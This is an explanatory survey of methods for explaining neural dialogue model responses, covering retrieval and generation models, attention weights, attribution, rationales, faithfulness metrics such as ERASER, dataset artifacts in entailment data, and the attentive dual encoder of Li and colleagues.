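# Explaining the responses of neural dialogue models

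## Dialogue models and what it means to explain a response

A neural dialogue model is a neural network that takes the earlier turns of a conversation (the dialogue history, or context) as input and returns the next turn (the response). Retrieval models score a list of ready-made candidates and return the highest-scoring one. Generation models build a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Neither type produces a reason along with the response. Researchers have tried to explain responses by inspecting weights inside the network, scoring the words and turns of the input, building models that pass through a readable intermediate step, collecting written justifications, and testing what information the network's internal vectors contain.

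Research on interpretable models came to dialogue late. Li, Li and colleagues (2019) proposed a retrieval model with attention weights meant for human inspection in *Toward Interpretability of Dual-Encoder Models for Dialogue Response Suggestions*. They noted that many interpretable models existed for question answering and textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), but few for dialogue. Most methods for explaining dialogue models therefore come from tasks where an input usually has one right answer. Much of the difficulty in applying them to dialogue arises because a remark in a conversation has many acceptable replies.

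*Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* (Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a conversation in a shop. A clerk offers help, and the customer asks where the Chinese-style clothing is and adds, "I want to buy a silk coat." The clerk leads the way and says of the clothes, "They're all handmade." A small generation model (a recurrent network with two layers of 128 units on each side) then produced the customer's next turn: "How much is it?" The reply is sensible, but nothing in it shows why the model produced it.

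### Scoring a list of candidates

A dual encoder consists of two networks, each of which turns a text into a vector. One encodes the history $x$, the other encodes a candidate $y$, and the score is the similarity of the two vectors. Humeau, Shuster and colleagues (2019), in *Poly-encoders*, who call this design a bi-encoder, use the dot product:

$$s(x, y) = u(x) \cdot v(y)$$

In the shop example, the model chooses "How much is it?" if the dot product of its vector $v(y)$ with the history vector $u(x)$ is larger than any other candidate's. Training raises the true reply's score relative to those of other replies. The details vary between models. For example, Lowe, Pow and colleagues (2015), in *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus*, put a learned matrix between the two vectors and turned the result into a probability that the history and reply belong together.

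This design is fast because the system can compute all candidate vectors in advance and store them. But it makes responses harder to explain. The encoder compresses the entire history into $u(x)$ before the candidate plays any part, so $u(x)$ is the same vector for every candidate. By the time the system compares the two vectors, "How much" and "buy" are no longer represented as separate words, so a method for identifying which word of the history matched which word of the reply has to recover the pairing somehow.

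A cross-encoder avoids this by joining the history and the candidate into one sequence and passing it through a single transformer, a network in which each token's representation can depend on every other token at each layer. A final linear step turns the output into a score. The representation of "coat" can then differ between a candidate about price and a candidate about fit. But each candidate needs its own pass through the whole network, which makes the design too slow for long lists of candidates.

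Both are usually evaluated by Recall@1, the share of test cases in which the correct response is ranked first. Recall@k is the share in which it is among the first k. On a test with 20 candidates per conversation, Humeau and colleagues measured 81.7% for their dual encoder and 84.8% for their cross-encoder, both starting from the same pre-trained network. A Recall@1 figure means little without the number of candidates. An early dual encoder by Lowe and colleagues reached 87.8% with two candidates and 60.4% with ten. Li and colleagues later ranked 1,000 candidates on data from the same source, where random guessing is right one time in a thousand. The correct response is defined as the one a person actually gave, so ranking a different candidate first counts as an error even if it would have been just as good.

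### Producing a response token by token

A generation model assigns a probability to every possible next token, takes one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y$ of $m$ tokens is the product of the steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(y_i \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}, x)$$

A dialogue model produces "How much is it?" by predicting each token in turn. The first token, "How", can depend only on the dialogue history. Once the model has generated "How much is", "it" is a likely next token in almost any shop conversation, whatever the clerk said. An explanation of the whole response combines these predictions and can hide that the history mattered for one token and hardly at all for another.

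Dialogue models also generate replies under different conditions from those they were trained in. *A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015) describes an early generator that, during training, predicts each token of a human reply from the true tokens before it. In use there is no true reply, so the network continues from its own earlier output. Many systems also pick the next token at random, in proportion to its probability. An explanation can then account for how probable a response was, but there is no further reason why that response was picked.

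Perplexity, the standard score for generators, belongs to the training side of that gap. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}, x)\Big)$$

and researchers normally compute it on the human reply. Lower values mean that the model found that reply less surprising. The small transformer that Sankar and colleagues trained on everyday dialogues had a perplexity of 28.7, about the uncertainty of an even choice among 29 tokens at every step. The division between the two families is looser than the scores suggest, by the way. Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, point out that a generator can rank candidates too, by the probability it gives to each.

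Today's chat assistants descend from the generators. The link is easiest to see in *DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), which joined all the turns of a Reddit conversation into one long text and trained a language model to continue it, on 147 million such exchanges. An assistant works on the same principle, with added formatting. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), special tokens mark off the system, developer, user and assistant messages. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the software appends the token that opens an assistant message and the model continues from there, so the product formula above applies unchanged.

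Assistants differ from older dialogue models in two ways that matter for explanation. The first is post-training. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) observe in *Flipping the Dialogue* that developers train assistants to give exhaustive, well-structured answers, which people rarely write. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a fine-tuning stage that applies the training loss to assistant turns and uses the other turns as context. A person's likely next reply, the standard for older models, is therefore a poor guide to what an assistant should say.

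The second difference is that an assistant's input contains text the user did not write. The released version of Apertus 1.5 inserts a short default system prompt when a conversation lacks one. In its optional thinking mode, it also generates reasoning before the visible answer, and LLM-jp-4 has a separate channel for such reasoning. The visible answer also depends on this text, so an account that covers only the user's words is incomplete. Size is another reason for caution, because a finding about a two-layer network from 2019 is evidence only about such networks until someone repeats it on a larger one.

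### Three datasets

The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus holds about 930,000 two-person conversations, which Lowe and colleagues extracted from chat rooms where users of the Ubuntu operating system help one another with technical problems. Up to 20 conversations run in a room at once, so the researchers separated them using people's habit of starting a message with the addressee's username. The conversations average just under eight turns and are full of commands, typos and half-sentences.

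Persona-Chat is cleaner and more artificial. Zhang and colleagues paired crowdworkers, gave each a persona of about five sentences ("I like to ski") and asked them to get to know each other, which produced 162,064 utterances in 10,907 dialogues. A model can receive the persona as extra input, in which case the reason for a response may also lie in the persona.

The silk coat example comes from *DailyDialog* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2017), a set of 13,118 dialogues collected from websites where learners practise English. This source explains the tidy grammar and the many conversations set in shops and restaurants. Annotators labelled every utterance with an emotion and a dialogue act, which is what the speaker is doing with the utterance (informing, asking, directing or committing to something). The labels are useful for testing what a model's vectors contain.

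### Which output the explanation is about

The explanation target is the exact output that an explanation accounts for. It can be the model's own response, a human reference response, or one response rather than another.

Suppose that the human customer in the shop had said "May I try this one on?", and suppose that someone deletes single words from the history and notes how far the log-probability of each reply falls. The figures here are invented:

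| Deleted word | Fall for "How much is it?" (the model's own response) | Fall for "May I try this one on?" (the human reference) | Fall in the first reply's lead over the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| buy | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| handmade | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| coat | 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.0 |

The main support for the model's own response is "buy", and the main support for the human reply is "coat", which is reasonable because people try coats on. "Buy" does not explain why the model asked about the price rather than about trying the coat on, because it supports both replies equally. The remaining support for asking about the price comes from "handmade", while "coat" favours asking about trying the coat on. All three columns are correct, but each would mislead a reader who took it as the answer to one of the other questions.

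For a dual encoder the contrast has a neat form. The lead of one candidate $y$ over another $y'$ is

$$s(x,y) - s(x,y') = u(x) \cdot \big(v(y) - v(y')\big)$$

so whatever the two candidate vectors have in common cancels. A cross-encoder allows no such shortcut, because its representation of the history changes with the candidate.

In retrieval, the model's response and the human reference are the same text whenever the model ranks the correct candidate first. In free generation they seldom match, so the human reply may be a strange thing to explain. Zhang and colleagues compared DialoGPT's replies, and one held-out human reply, with five other human replies to the same conversation. On BLEU-4, a common measure of word overlap, DialoGPT scored 6.05% with beam search, which extends several partial replies in parallel, and the held-out human reply scored 3.13%. The researchers think the model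 scored higher because a trained model tends towards the middle of all possible replies, whereas any one person's reply may lie far from it, and not because its replies are more human. Explaining the probability of the human reply therefore often means explaining a sentence that the model would never have produced. Perplexity has the same limitation, since it is based on the probability the model assigns to the human reply.

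### The forms an explanation takes

An attention weight is the share that a model gives to one position when it averages the representations of several. The weights over all positions add up to one, so they are easy to display as shading over the words. The darkest word is not necessarily the reason for the response, because its weight belongs to the vector at that word's position, and after a few layers this vector also carries information from neighbouring words.

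Attribution scores each word, span or turn of the input for its contribution to an output. The table above shows attribution by perturbation, which involves deleting or shuffling parts of the input and recording how the output changes. Other methods use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input vector.

A rationale is a part of the input, or a written statement, offered as the reason for an output. The phrase "buy a silk coat" could be a rationale taken from the input. A written statement, such as "customers ask about the price before they buy", may contain ideas that are not in the input.

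A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors while keeping the model frozen. If a probe can classify the clerk's last turn as a statement rather than a question from the history vector alone, the vector contains that information, but the model may not use it when forming a response.

### Convincing and correct

An explanation of the shop response can be plausible and still be false of the model that produced it. Most readers would accept that the customer asks the price because the clerk has just said that the coats are handmade, and handmade clothes tend to be expensive. But if the model returns "How much is it?" whenever the word "buy" occurs anywhere in the history, that explanation is false. Deleting the clerk's remark, or changing it to say that a machine made every coat, would not change the response.

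Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation looks right to people. Faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what actually produced the output. In the example, the story about handmade clothes is plausible but unfaithful. The faithful explanation, "because the word 'buy' occurs", sounds implausible. There is also some reason to doubt the plausible story for the real model behind the example. When Sankar and colleagues shuffled the words within each turn, making the history gibberish, the model again produced "How much is it?" The word "handmade" was still in the input and may have influenced the response, but the model did not need a readable sentence about handmade coats to produce it.

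People's ratings of explanations measure plausibility, and they can favour explanations that we have little reason to think are faithful. *INTERROLANG*, by Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, presents a system that lets users question text classifiers through a chat window. Some of its answers are attributions computed from the classifier's gradients, and others are rationales written by a separate language model. Users judged 62.5% of the rationales helpful, against 42.3% of the attributions. They also rated the rationales correct more often (62.1% against 55.9%), although a person who sees a single answer can hardly check it against the classifier's computation. In a second test, both kinds of explanation helped people predict the classifier's label. This is limited evidence of faithfulness, since a text written to justify a label is likely to reveal it.

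InterroLang uses dialogue to explain another model, which is different from explaining a dialogue model. The two are easy to confuse, especially because one of InterroLang's classifiers was trained on DailyDialog, but that classifier only assigns dialogue-act labels to utterances and never chooses or writes a reply. In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 practitioners in medicine and policy, 24 of whom wanted explanations through some form of interactive dialogue. But the models those practitioners work with diagnose diseases or assess loans. Explaining a dialogue model means explaining its responses, and the explanation can take any form, including a table of numbers.

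## What explanation methods assumed in question answering and textual entailment

Researchers often tested explanation methods on textual entailment before trying them on dialogue. In this task, the model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It labels the pair as entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the two conflict, or neutral if the hypothesis might be true or false given the premise. The usual dataset is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which contains 570,000 pairs. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses.

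### Matching words across two sentences

Someone checking by hand whether one sentence follows from another might take each word of the hypothesis and look for support in the premise. Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, built a network that works in roughly this way. One recurrent network reads the premise and produces a vector $p_i$ at each word. A second one reads the hypothesis, and at each hypothesis word $t$ the model computes a new set of attention weights over the premise:

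$$\alpha_{t,i} = \operatorname{softmax}_i\big(w^\top \tanh(W^y p_i + W^h h_t + W^r r_{t-1})\big)$$

$$r_t = \sum_i \alpha_{t,i}\, p_i + \tanh(W^t r_{t-1})$$

Here $h_t$ is the second network's vector at word $t$, $w$ and the matrices $W$ are learned, and $r_t$ is a running summary of the premise. The weights form a grid with one row per hypothesis word and one column per premise word, which is easy to print as a heatmap.

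The model reached 83.5% accuracy on SNLI, compared with 80.9% for a network of the same size without attention. The heatmaps also looked sensible, linking "trashcan" to "garbage can", "airplane" to "aircraft" and "kids" to "boy" and "girl". But the researchers had picked the examples by hand from ten random draws, and they warned readers to interpret the weights with care. The classifier receives $r_N$ together with $h_N$, the last vector of the hypothesis network. That network starts from the premise network's memory, so $h_N$ contains information about the premise that isn't reflected in the attention weights. When the two sentences were unrelated, the weights fell on function words. Researchers later disputed how far attention weights explain anything.

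### Selecting words before predicting

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, removed that kind of side route. Their model has a generator, which reads the input $x$ and decides for each word whether to keep it ($z_t = 1$) or drop it ($z_t = 0$), and an encoder, which predicts the target $y$ from the kept words alone. Nobody shows the generator which words are right. Training adjusts both parts to minimise one expected cost:

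$$\min_{\theta_e, \theta_g} \sum_{(x,y)} \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{gen}(x)} \Big[ \lVert \mathrm{enc}(z,x) - y \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z \rVert + \lambda_2 \sum_t \lvert z_t - z_{t-1} \rvert \Big]$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second adds $\lambda_1$ for every kept word, and the third adds $\lambda_2$ whenever the selection switches on or off, which favours phrases. Three neighbouring words in the middle of a text add $3\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2$, while three isolated ones add $3\lambda_1 + 6\lambda_2$. A review of 145 words, the average in the data, has $2^{145}$ possible selections, which is too many to sum over, so the researchers sampled a few per text and estimated the gradient from those.

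Lei and colleagues tested the model on beer reviews, where it had to predict a reviewer's ratings for appearance, smell and palate. For a five-star appearance rating, the rationale might be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Earlier researchers had labelled the sentences of about 1,000 reviews by the aspect they describe, so Lei and colleagues could measure the share of selected words that came from the right sentences. It was 96.3% for appearance, 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate, compared with 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3% for an attention model that selected about as many words.

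These results depended on the choice of training data. Reviewers who like one aspect of a beer tend to like the others, with an average correlation of 63.5% between ratings, so the researchers trained on a subset of reviews in which the ratings diverged. They also chose tasks with little ambiguity about what counts as a rationale. Their second task, finding similar questions on a forum for Ubuntu users, was closer to dialogue. Mean average precision, a measure of ranking quality, was 53.0% with the full body of each question and 54.6% with about 12% of the question's words. However, a remark and its reply need not share a subject, as two similar questions do.

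Since the encoder sees only the kept words, we know it used nothing else. We know less about the generator, because it reads the whole text and could in effect compute the rating first, then select words that signal it.

### Human explanations and a common benchmark

For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) asked crowdworkers to explain the labels in SNLI. Workers saw the premise, hypothesis and label, highlighted the words they thought essential, and wrote a sentence using them. They had to highlight at least one word in the premise for entailment and words in both sentences for contradiction, while for neutral pairs they could highlight words only in the hypothesis. In a sample of 1,000 explanations, the researchers found an error rate of about 10% overall and nearly 20% for entailment, where the hypothesis often repeats part of the premise and leaves little to explain.

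One model was trained to predict a label and generate an explanation for it. Its label accuracy, 83.96%, was practically the same as without explanations, but among the first 100 test pairs, only about 35% of the explanations for correctly labelled pairs were right. Another model generated the explanation first, and a classifier then chose the label from the explanation alone. The share of correct explanations rose to 64%, while label accuracy fell to 81.71%. This order works because the wording of an explanation tends to indicate the label, and a classifier given only the explanation predicted the label correctly 96.83% of the time.

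Camburu and colleagues had to grade these explanations by hand because BLEU, a measure of word overlap, did not reflect whether they were correct. Measured against human explanations, the first model's explanations scored 22.40 and a further human explanation scored 22.51, although most of the model's explanations were wrong. According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), later papers still compared 50 to 100 explanations by hand.

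By 2019 research groups were using different datasets and different measures. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, put seven datasets into one format, including e-SNLI, film reviews, yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages and reports of clinical trials. Each example comes with a label and with the snippets that people marked as supporting it. Overlap with those snippets measures plausibility. For faithfulness the researchers proposed two scores. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability of the class $j$ that the model predicts for input $x$, and let $r$ be the rationale:

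$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Suppose that a model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.90. Without the rationale the probability is 0.40, and with the rationale alone it is 0.85 (invented figures). Comprehensiveness is then 0.50 and sufficiency 0.05. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because the prediction suffers without it, and a sufficiency near zero, because little else is needed. For methods that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and averaged the results. On e-SNLI they obtained these figures:

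| Source of token scores | Agreement with human highlights | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradients | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME runs the model on many copies of the input with words missing and fits a simple model to the outputs. Its lead is large, but it may have an advantage because the test also removes words. Attention barely beats random scores on comprehensiveness and does worse than random on sufficiency. The gap between plausibility and faithfulness was even wider on the clinical trials, where attention agreed well with the snippets that people marked (0.506, against 0.014 for random scores) but had a comprehensiveness of −0.002. The classifier was poor at that task, so no method scored much above zero on comprehensiveness.

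DeYoung and colleagues did not claim that these were the best possible metrics, and they called the measurement of faithfulness an open question.

### Five shared assumptions

All this work relies on features of the tasks that nobody had much reason to question at the time.

1. **A small, fixed set of outputs.** SNLI has three labels, and both ERASER scores need the probability of a class. The beer ratings are numbers on a fixed scale.
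2. **One correct answer.** Lei and colleagues' generator learns which words to keep from the distance between a prediction and the one true rating.
3. **Decisive evidence inside the input.** In the question-answering dataset that Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, collected, every answer is a segment of the passage. When DeYoung and colleagues adopted a fact-checking dataset, they left out the claims labelled "not enough information".
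4. **A visible link between input words and answer.** "Trashcan" and "garbage can" can be joined by a line on a heatmap, and anyone can see why.
5. **Human annotations to compare with.** On six of the ERASER datasets, annotators' agreement on which words to mark, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.62 to 0.85.

An entailment pair from e-SNLI meets all of these reasonably well. The premise is "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck", the hypothesis is "A man is touching a truck", and the label is entailment. For comparison, in an invented chat, a friend writes, "Finally finished painting the kitchen. My arms are killing me," and a model replies, "Pizza tonight, then?"

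| Assumption | The truck pair | The kitchen chat |
|---|---|---|
| Small, fixed set of outputs | Holds: three labels | Fails for a generator, which can produce any text. A retrieval model has a fixed list, but often a very long one |
| One correct answer | Holds: entailment | Fails: "What colour did you choose?" would be just as good |
| Decisive evidence in the input | Mostly holds, given the everyday knowledge that leaning on something involves touching it | Fails: nothing in the message settles on pizza |
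| Visible link from words to answer | Holds: "leans over" goes with "touching" | Weak: "kitchen" has to do with food, but the message never mentions eating |
| Human annotations to compare with | Holds: e-SNLI supplies them | Doubtful: annotators could reasonably mark "kitchen" (no cooking today), "arms" (too tired to cook) or "finally finished" (time to celebrate) |

If the friend had instead asked when the paint shop closes, and the opening hours had appeared earlier in the conversation, the exchange would effectively be question answering. The degree to which the assumptions fail therefore varies from turn to turn, and an average over a dialogue dataset can hide this variation.

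The lack of a single correct answer also causes a numerical problem. Probability spreads over so many acceptable replies that even a very good one might have a probability of one in a hundred million. Its comprehensiveness can then never exceed 0.00000001, whatever words we delete. Differences in log-probability avoid this, but they have no upper limit, so scores for different responses are hard to compare. Dialogue also has no "predicted class" to put into the formula, so someone has to choose the explanation target.

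### Right answers without the evidence

The third and fourth assumptions were also doubtful in the original tasks. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on SNLI hypotheses without their premises. It should have done little better than chance, but it chose the correct label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text, it scored about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common label.

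The cause is how the crowdworkers wrote the sentences. Each saw a caption and had to invent one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false, and many developed habits. For a false sentence, they used "nobody" or "no", or described someone sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For a true one, they replaced a dog with an "animal" or said the scene was "outdoors". The sample answer in the instructions was about animals outdoors, which probably encouraged this. Neutral sentences, the ones that might be true, were longer because workers tended to add a purpose or a cause.

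Gururangan and colleagues then divided the SNLI test set into pairs that their classifier labelled correctly and pairs that it did not. The best of three strong entailment models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. Removing the easy pairs from the training data creates new patterns. Without the contradictions that contain "no", the word becomes a sign of the other labels. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found the same weakness in data written by language models. Researchers were still training models to rely less on such cues in 2026 (*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*).

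An entailment model that predicts "contradiction" because the hypothesis contains "nobody" is like a dialogue model that asks the price whenever it sees "buy". A heatmap that pairs words of the premise with words of the hypothesis then describes a comparison the model didn't make. Written explanations are harder to produce from the hypothesis alone. Camburu and colleagues trained one network to predict the label from the hypothesis and another to generate the explanation from it. On the first 100 test pairs, the first network got 66 labels right and the second got about 7 explanations right.

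Models could also do well on some reading comprehension tests without the full input. *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) trained models on passages paired with random questions, or questions paired with random passages. If a task needs both, accuracy should collapse. On Who-did-What, where a model fills in a missing name in a news sentence with the help of another article on the same events, a model without the right question still scored 52.2%, against 67.0% with it. Models given only the passage scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 artificial tasks in the bAbI set, and on one of these the model did better without the question (60% against 39%). In a test built from children's books, models given only the last of twenty sentences often did about as well as models given all of them.

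Shortcuts worked much less well on SQuAD. A model scored 79.1 on the standard measure of overlap with the true answer, but only 14.8 when given the wrong questions and 4.0 when given the wrong passages. So shortcuts depend on the dataset, and researchers can find them by withholding part of the input. They can run the same check on response selection, which has its own shortcuts.

### What happens when words are missing

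Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed that trouble can arise even when a model has had the complete input in training. They scored each word $x_i$ by deleting it, as in the silk coat table, but used the plain probability of the predicted answer $y$ instead of its logarithm:

$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

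Explanation methods usually highlight the words with the highest importance values. Feng and colleagues instead removed the words with the lowest values, one at a time, for as long as the prediction stayed the same. The remaining words should be the ones that matter to the prediction. But this method reduced the SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", and the model still gave the correct answer, with its confidence rising from 0.78 to 0.91.

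This example was typical: SQuAD questions were shortened to an average of 2.27 words and SNLI hypotheses to 1.50. People scored 31.7 on the shortened SQuAD questions, compared with 80.6 on the originals. When asked to choose between a shortened question and one with words removed at random, they were split almost evenly. The researchers attributed the models' behavior to overconfidence, since ordinary training does not train a model to be uncertain about meaningless inputs. After they trained the models further to be uncertain on the shortened inputs, the question that had been reduced to "did" was reduced to "spend Astor money on ?" instead, and accuracy on normal questions did not fall.

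Deleting the least important word can also rearrange the heatmap. In one question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one other word was deleted. But some of the strange results come from the model rather than the importance scores. In a question about where the Broncos practised, "Broncos" had the lowest importance even though the passage mentioned two teams, and the score correctly reflected the model's behaviour.

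A more serious objection is that these tests give the model inputs unlike those it was trained on. A model trained on complete questions has never received "did" as a question, so no training example has shaped its response. Sufficiency is especially prone to this problem because it can leave only one word in twenty. A low probability may then mean that the missing words mattered, or only that the input was unfamiliar. A test called ROAR addresses this by retraining the model on inputs with the supposedly important words or pixels removed.

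Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, found the usual form of this objection too weak. A retrained model is a different model, and for the original one we know that removing the words caused the fall. They object instead that the size of the fall also depends on things nobody means to explain, such as the model's random starting weights. They imagine a model that classifies single words as positive or negative, where we "remove" a word by replacing it with a mask symbol that never occurred in training. If the model happens to give the mask a 0.5 probability of being positive, a word with a probability of 0.95 has an importance of 0.45. If different starting weights had led to 0.9 for the mask, the same word would have an importance of 0.05 (the figures are invented).

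Their remedy is to add a second copy of each training example, with most of the words removed at random and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets and made the models much more robust to missing words. However, only people who can train the model can use this remedy, which rules out most users of a commercial chat assistant.

### The objection in 2025 and 2026

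Researchers still use both ERASER scores. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) calls them widely adopted, and *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies them to large language models with attention layers removed. Most users of the scores now know the objection and look for a less disruptive way to remove words. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) adds versions of the scores that blank out part of each token's vector in proportion to the token's importance. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces words with a "redacted" marker to keep the grammar intact. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), the prompt tells the model that some words may be redacted and allows it to answer "unknown". This makes sensible use of the model's ability to follow instructions and addresses the overconfidence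 that Feng and colleagues found, but it also changes the question the model answers.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which an attribution is faithful only if its scores predict the effect of changing the input and training prepared the model for inputs changed in that way. Deletion tests on an ordinary model fail the second condition, however well they do on the first. This definition turns a position close to that of Hase and colleagues into a requirement.

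*ICE* (2026) compares ways of removing words and finds that faithfulness scores differed by up to 44 percentage points depending on whether the test deleted words or replaced them with others. In 18 of 56 English set-ups that used deletion, the attributions were "anti-faithful" when compared with randomised baselines. Replacing words is not neutral either, since the new words may preserve some of the information that the test is meant to remove. A single faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence. A result is more convincing if it holds for several ways of removing words and beats random selections of the same size, a control that *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses in its comparison.

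Some of this carries over to chat assistants. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) computes comprehensiveness and sufficiency for a prompt and a fixed response on six large language models. The response takes the place of the class, so no label set is needed. Deletion may produce less unusual inputs in dialogue than in question answering, because people send fragments, and the Ubuntu chat logs contain many half-sentences. But a shortened message is then likely to be an ordinary message with a different meaning. Without "painting", the friend's first sentence reads "Finally finished the kitchen", which could come from someone who has just built one. If the reply changes, the model may be responding sensibly to the new meaning, so the size of the change is a poor measure of what "painting" contributed to the original reply.

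## Attention weights as an explanation

A model computes its attention weights on the complete input, so reading them avoids the unfamiliar text that deletion tests create by changing the input. It also takes almost no extra computation. For both reasons, attention weights were an obvious way to explain the choices of a retrieval model.

*RAP-Net* (Huang, Chiang and colleagues, 2019) presents a recurrent model that picks a response from 100 candidates. The model uses several kinds of attention to compare every word in the conversation history or the candidate with the other text, and passes the results to the encoder as extra numbers. On Ubuntu chat logs, removing the attention between history and candidate lowered the average of two ranking measures from 66.45 to 56.66. The researchers plotted the extra numbers for one conversation to see what the attention had learned. "Breezy", the name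 of an Ubuntu release, occurred in both texts and scored high. The word "ipod" in the history also scored high. The response doesn't mention iPods, but it does mention "gtkpod", a program for managing them.

The researchers left out three of the four kinds of attention because their numbers were close to zero with no obvious pattern. They also warned that the patterns in the fourth kind varied between training runs.

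### Inside the attentive dual encoder

Li and colleagues designed a model around attention that people could inspect. They started from a plain dual encoder that averages the word vectors in the history and in the candidate separately, then compares the two averages by cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one).

The attentive version keeps the word vectors separate for longer. Let $h^x_i$ be the encoder's vector at word $i$ of the history and $h^y_j$ its vector at word $j$ of the candidate. The model fills a grid with the similarity of every pair:

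$$S_{ij} = \cos(h^x_i, h^y_j)$$

For each history word, a softmax turns that word's row of the grid into shares that add up to one, and the model keeps the largest share, $m_i$. A further softmax, this time over the history words, produces the final weights:

$$m_i = \max_j \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{S_{ik}}} \qquad\qquad a^x_i = \frac{e^{m_i}}{\sum_k e^{m_k}}$$

The candidate's words get their weights $a^y_j$ in the same way, from the columns. The score is the dot product of the two weighted averages:

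$$\text{score}(x,y) = \Big(\sum_i a^x_i h^x_i\Big) \cdot \Big(\sum_j a^y_j h^y_j\Big)$$

Here the history vector depends on the candidate, whereas an ordinary dual encoder uses the same one for every candidate. The word "buy" can therefore get more weight when the candidate is "How much is it?" than when it is "May I try this one on?". The system can still store each candidate's word vectors in advance, but it has to compute a new grid for every pair of history and candidate.

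Training uses batches of 64 true pairs. For each history, the other 63 responses in the batch serve as wrong answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i} \log \frac{\exp(\text{score}(x^i,y^i)/\gamma)}{\sum_j \exp(\text{score}(x^i,y^j)/\gamma)}$$

The constant $\gamma$ scales the scores. A symmetric term trains the model to find the right history for each response. If a batch contains two conversations in shops, training may treat "How much is it?" as a wrong response to one of them even though it would fit.

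Attention trained on this loss alone put dark shading on words such as "about" and "perhaps". Li and colleagues therefore added a penalty, on the idea that whatever the weights leave out should reveal little about the response. They collected the leftovers in an "unattended" vector,

$$\bar h^x = \sum_i (1 - a^x_i)\, h^x_i$$

and trained the model to reduce the mutual information between this vector and the response, that is, how much one reveals about the other. Mutual information is hard to compute for vectors of this size. A second network, which learns to tell true pairs from mismatched ones, supplies an estimate, and the two networks train against each other.

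Their last addition, the residual link, deals with the encoder, a three-layer transformer. Citing earlier work, they say that a word's vector retains about 50% of the information in the original word embedding after one transformer layer and 7.5% after ten. (An embedding is the vector a word has before the network combines it with its neighbours.) A weight on position $i$ is therefore only partly a weight on word $i$. They passed the raw embedding through one extra layer to obtain a vector $r^x_i$ and replaced $h^x_i$ with the mixture $\alpha h^x_i + (1-\alpha) r^x_i$, choosing $\alpha$ on validation data.

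### What the ablation measured

An ablation compares versions of a model with parts added or removed. Li and colleagues measured Recall@1 with 20 candidates on Persona-Chat and 1,000 on Ubuntu:

| Model | Persona | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| Plain dual encoder | 35.2 | 7.6 |
| With attention | 35.8 | 15.9 |
| With attention and penalty | 38.0 | 16.0 |
| With attention and residual link | 36.2 | 15.3 |
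| With everything | 38.1 | 15.6 |

Attention added only 0.6 points on Persona, where most of the gain came from the penalty. On Ubuntu, attention doubled the score, and the full model did slightly worse than the one with attention alone. The researchers gave one figure per model and did not report the variation between training runs, so differences of a few tenths are hard to interpret.

The jump on Ubuntu may not be all due to attention. According to the printed formulas, the plain model scores candidates by cosine and the attentive one by dot product, so the comparison changes two things at once. On Ubuntu, the researchers also added the logarithm of each response's frequency to its score. With natural logarithms, a tenfold difference in frequency changes the score by 2.3, while two cosines can differ by at most 2. If the plain model ranked candidates this way, no conversation history could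 lift a response above one used ten times as often. The attentive model would not have this limit, because dot products are unbounded.

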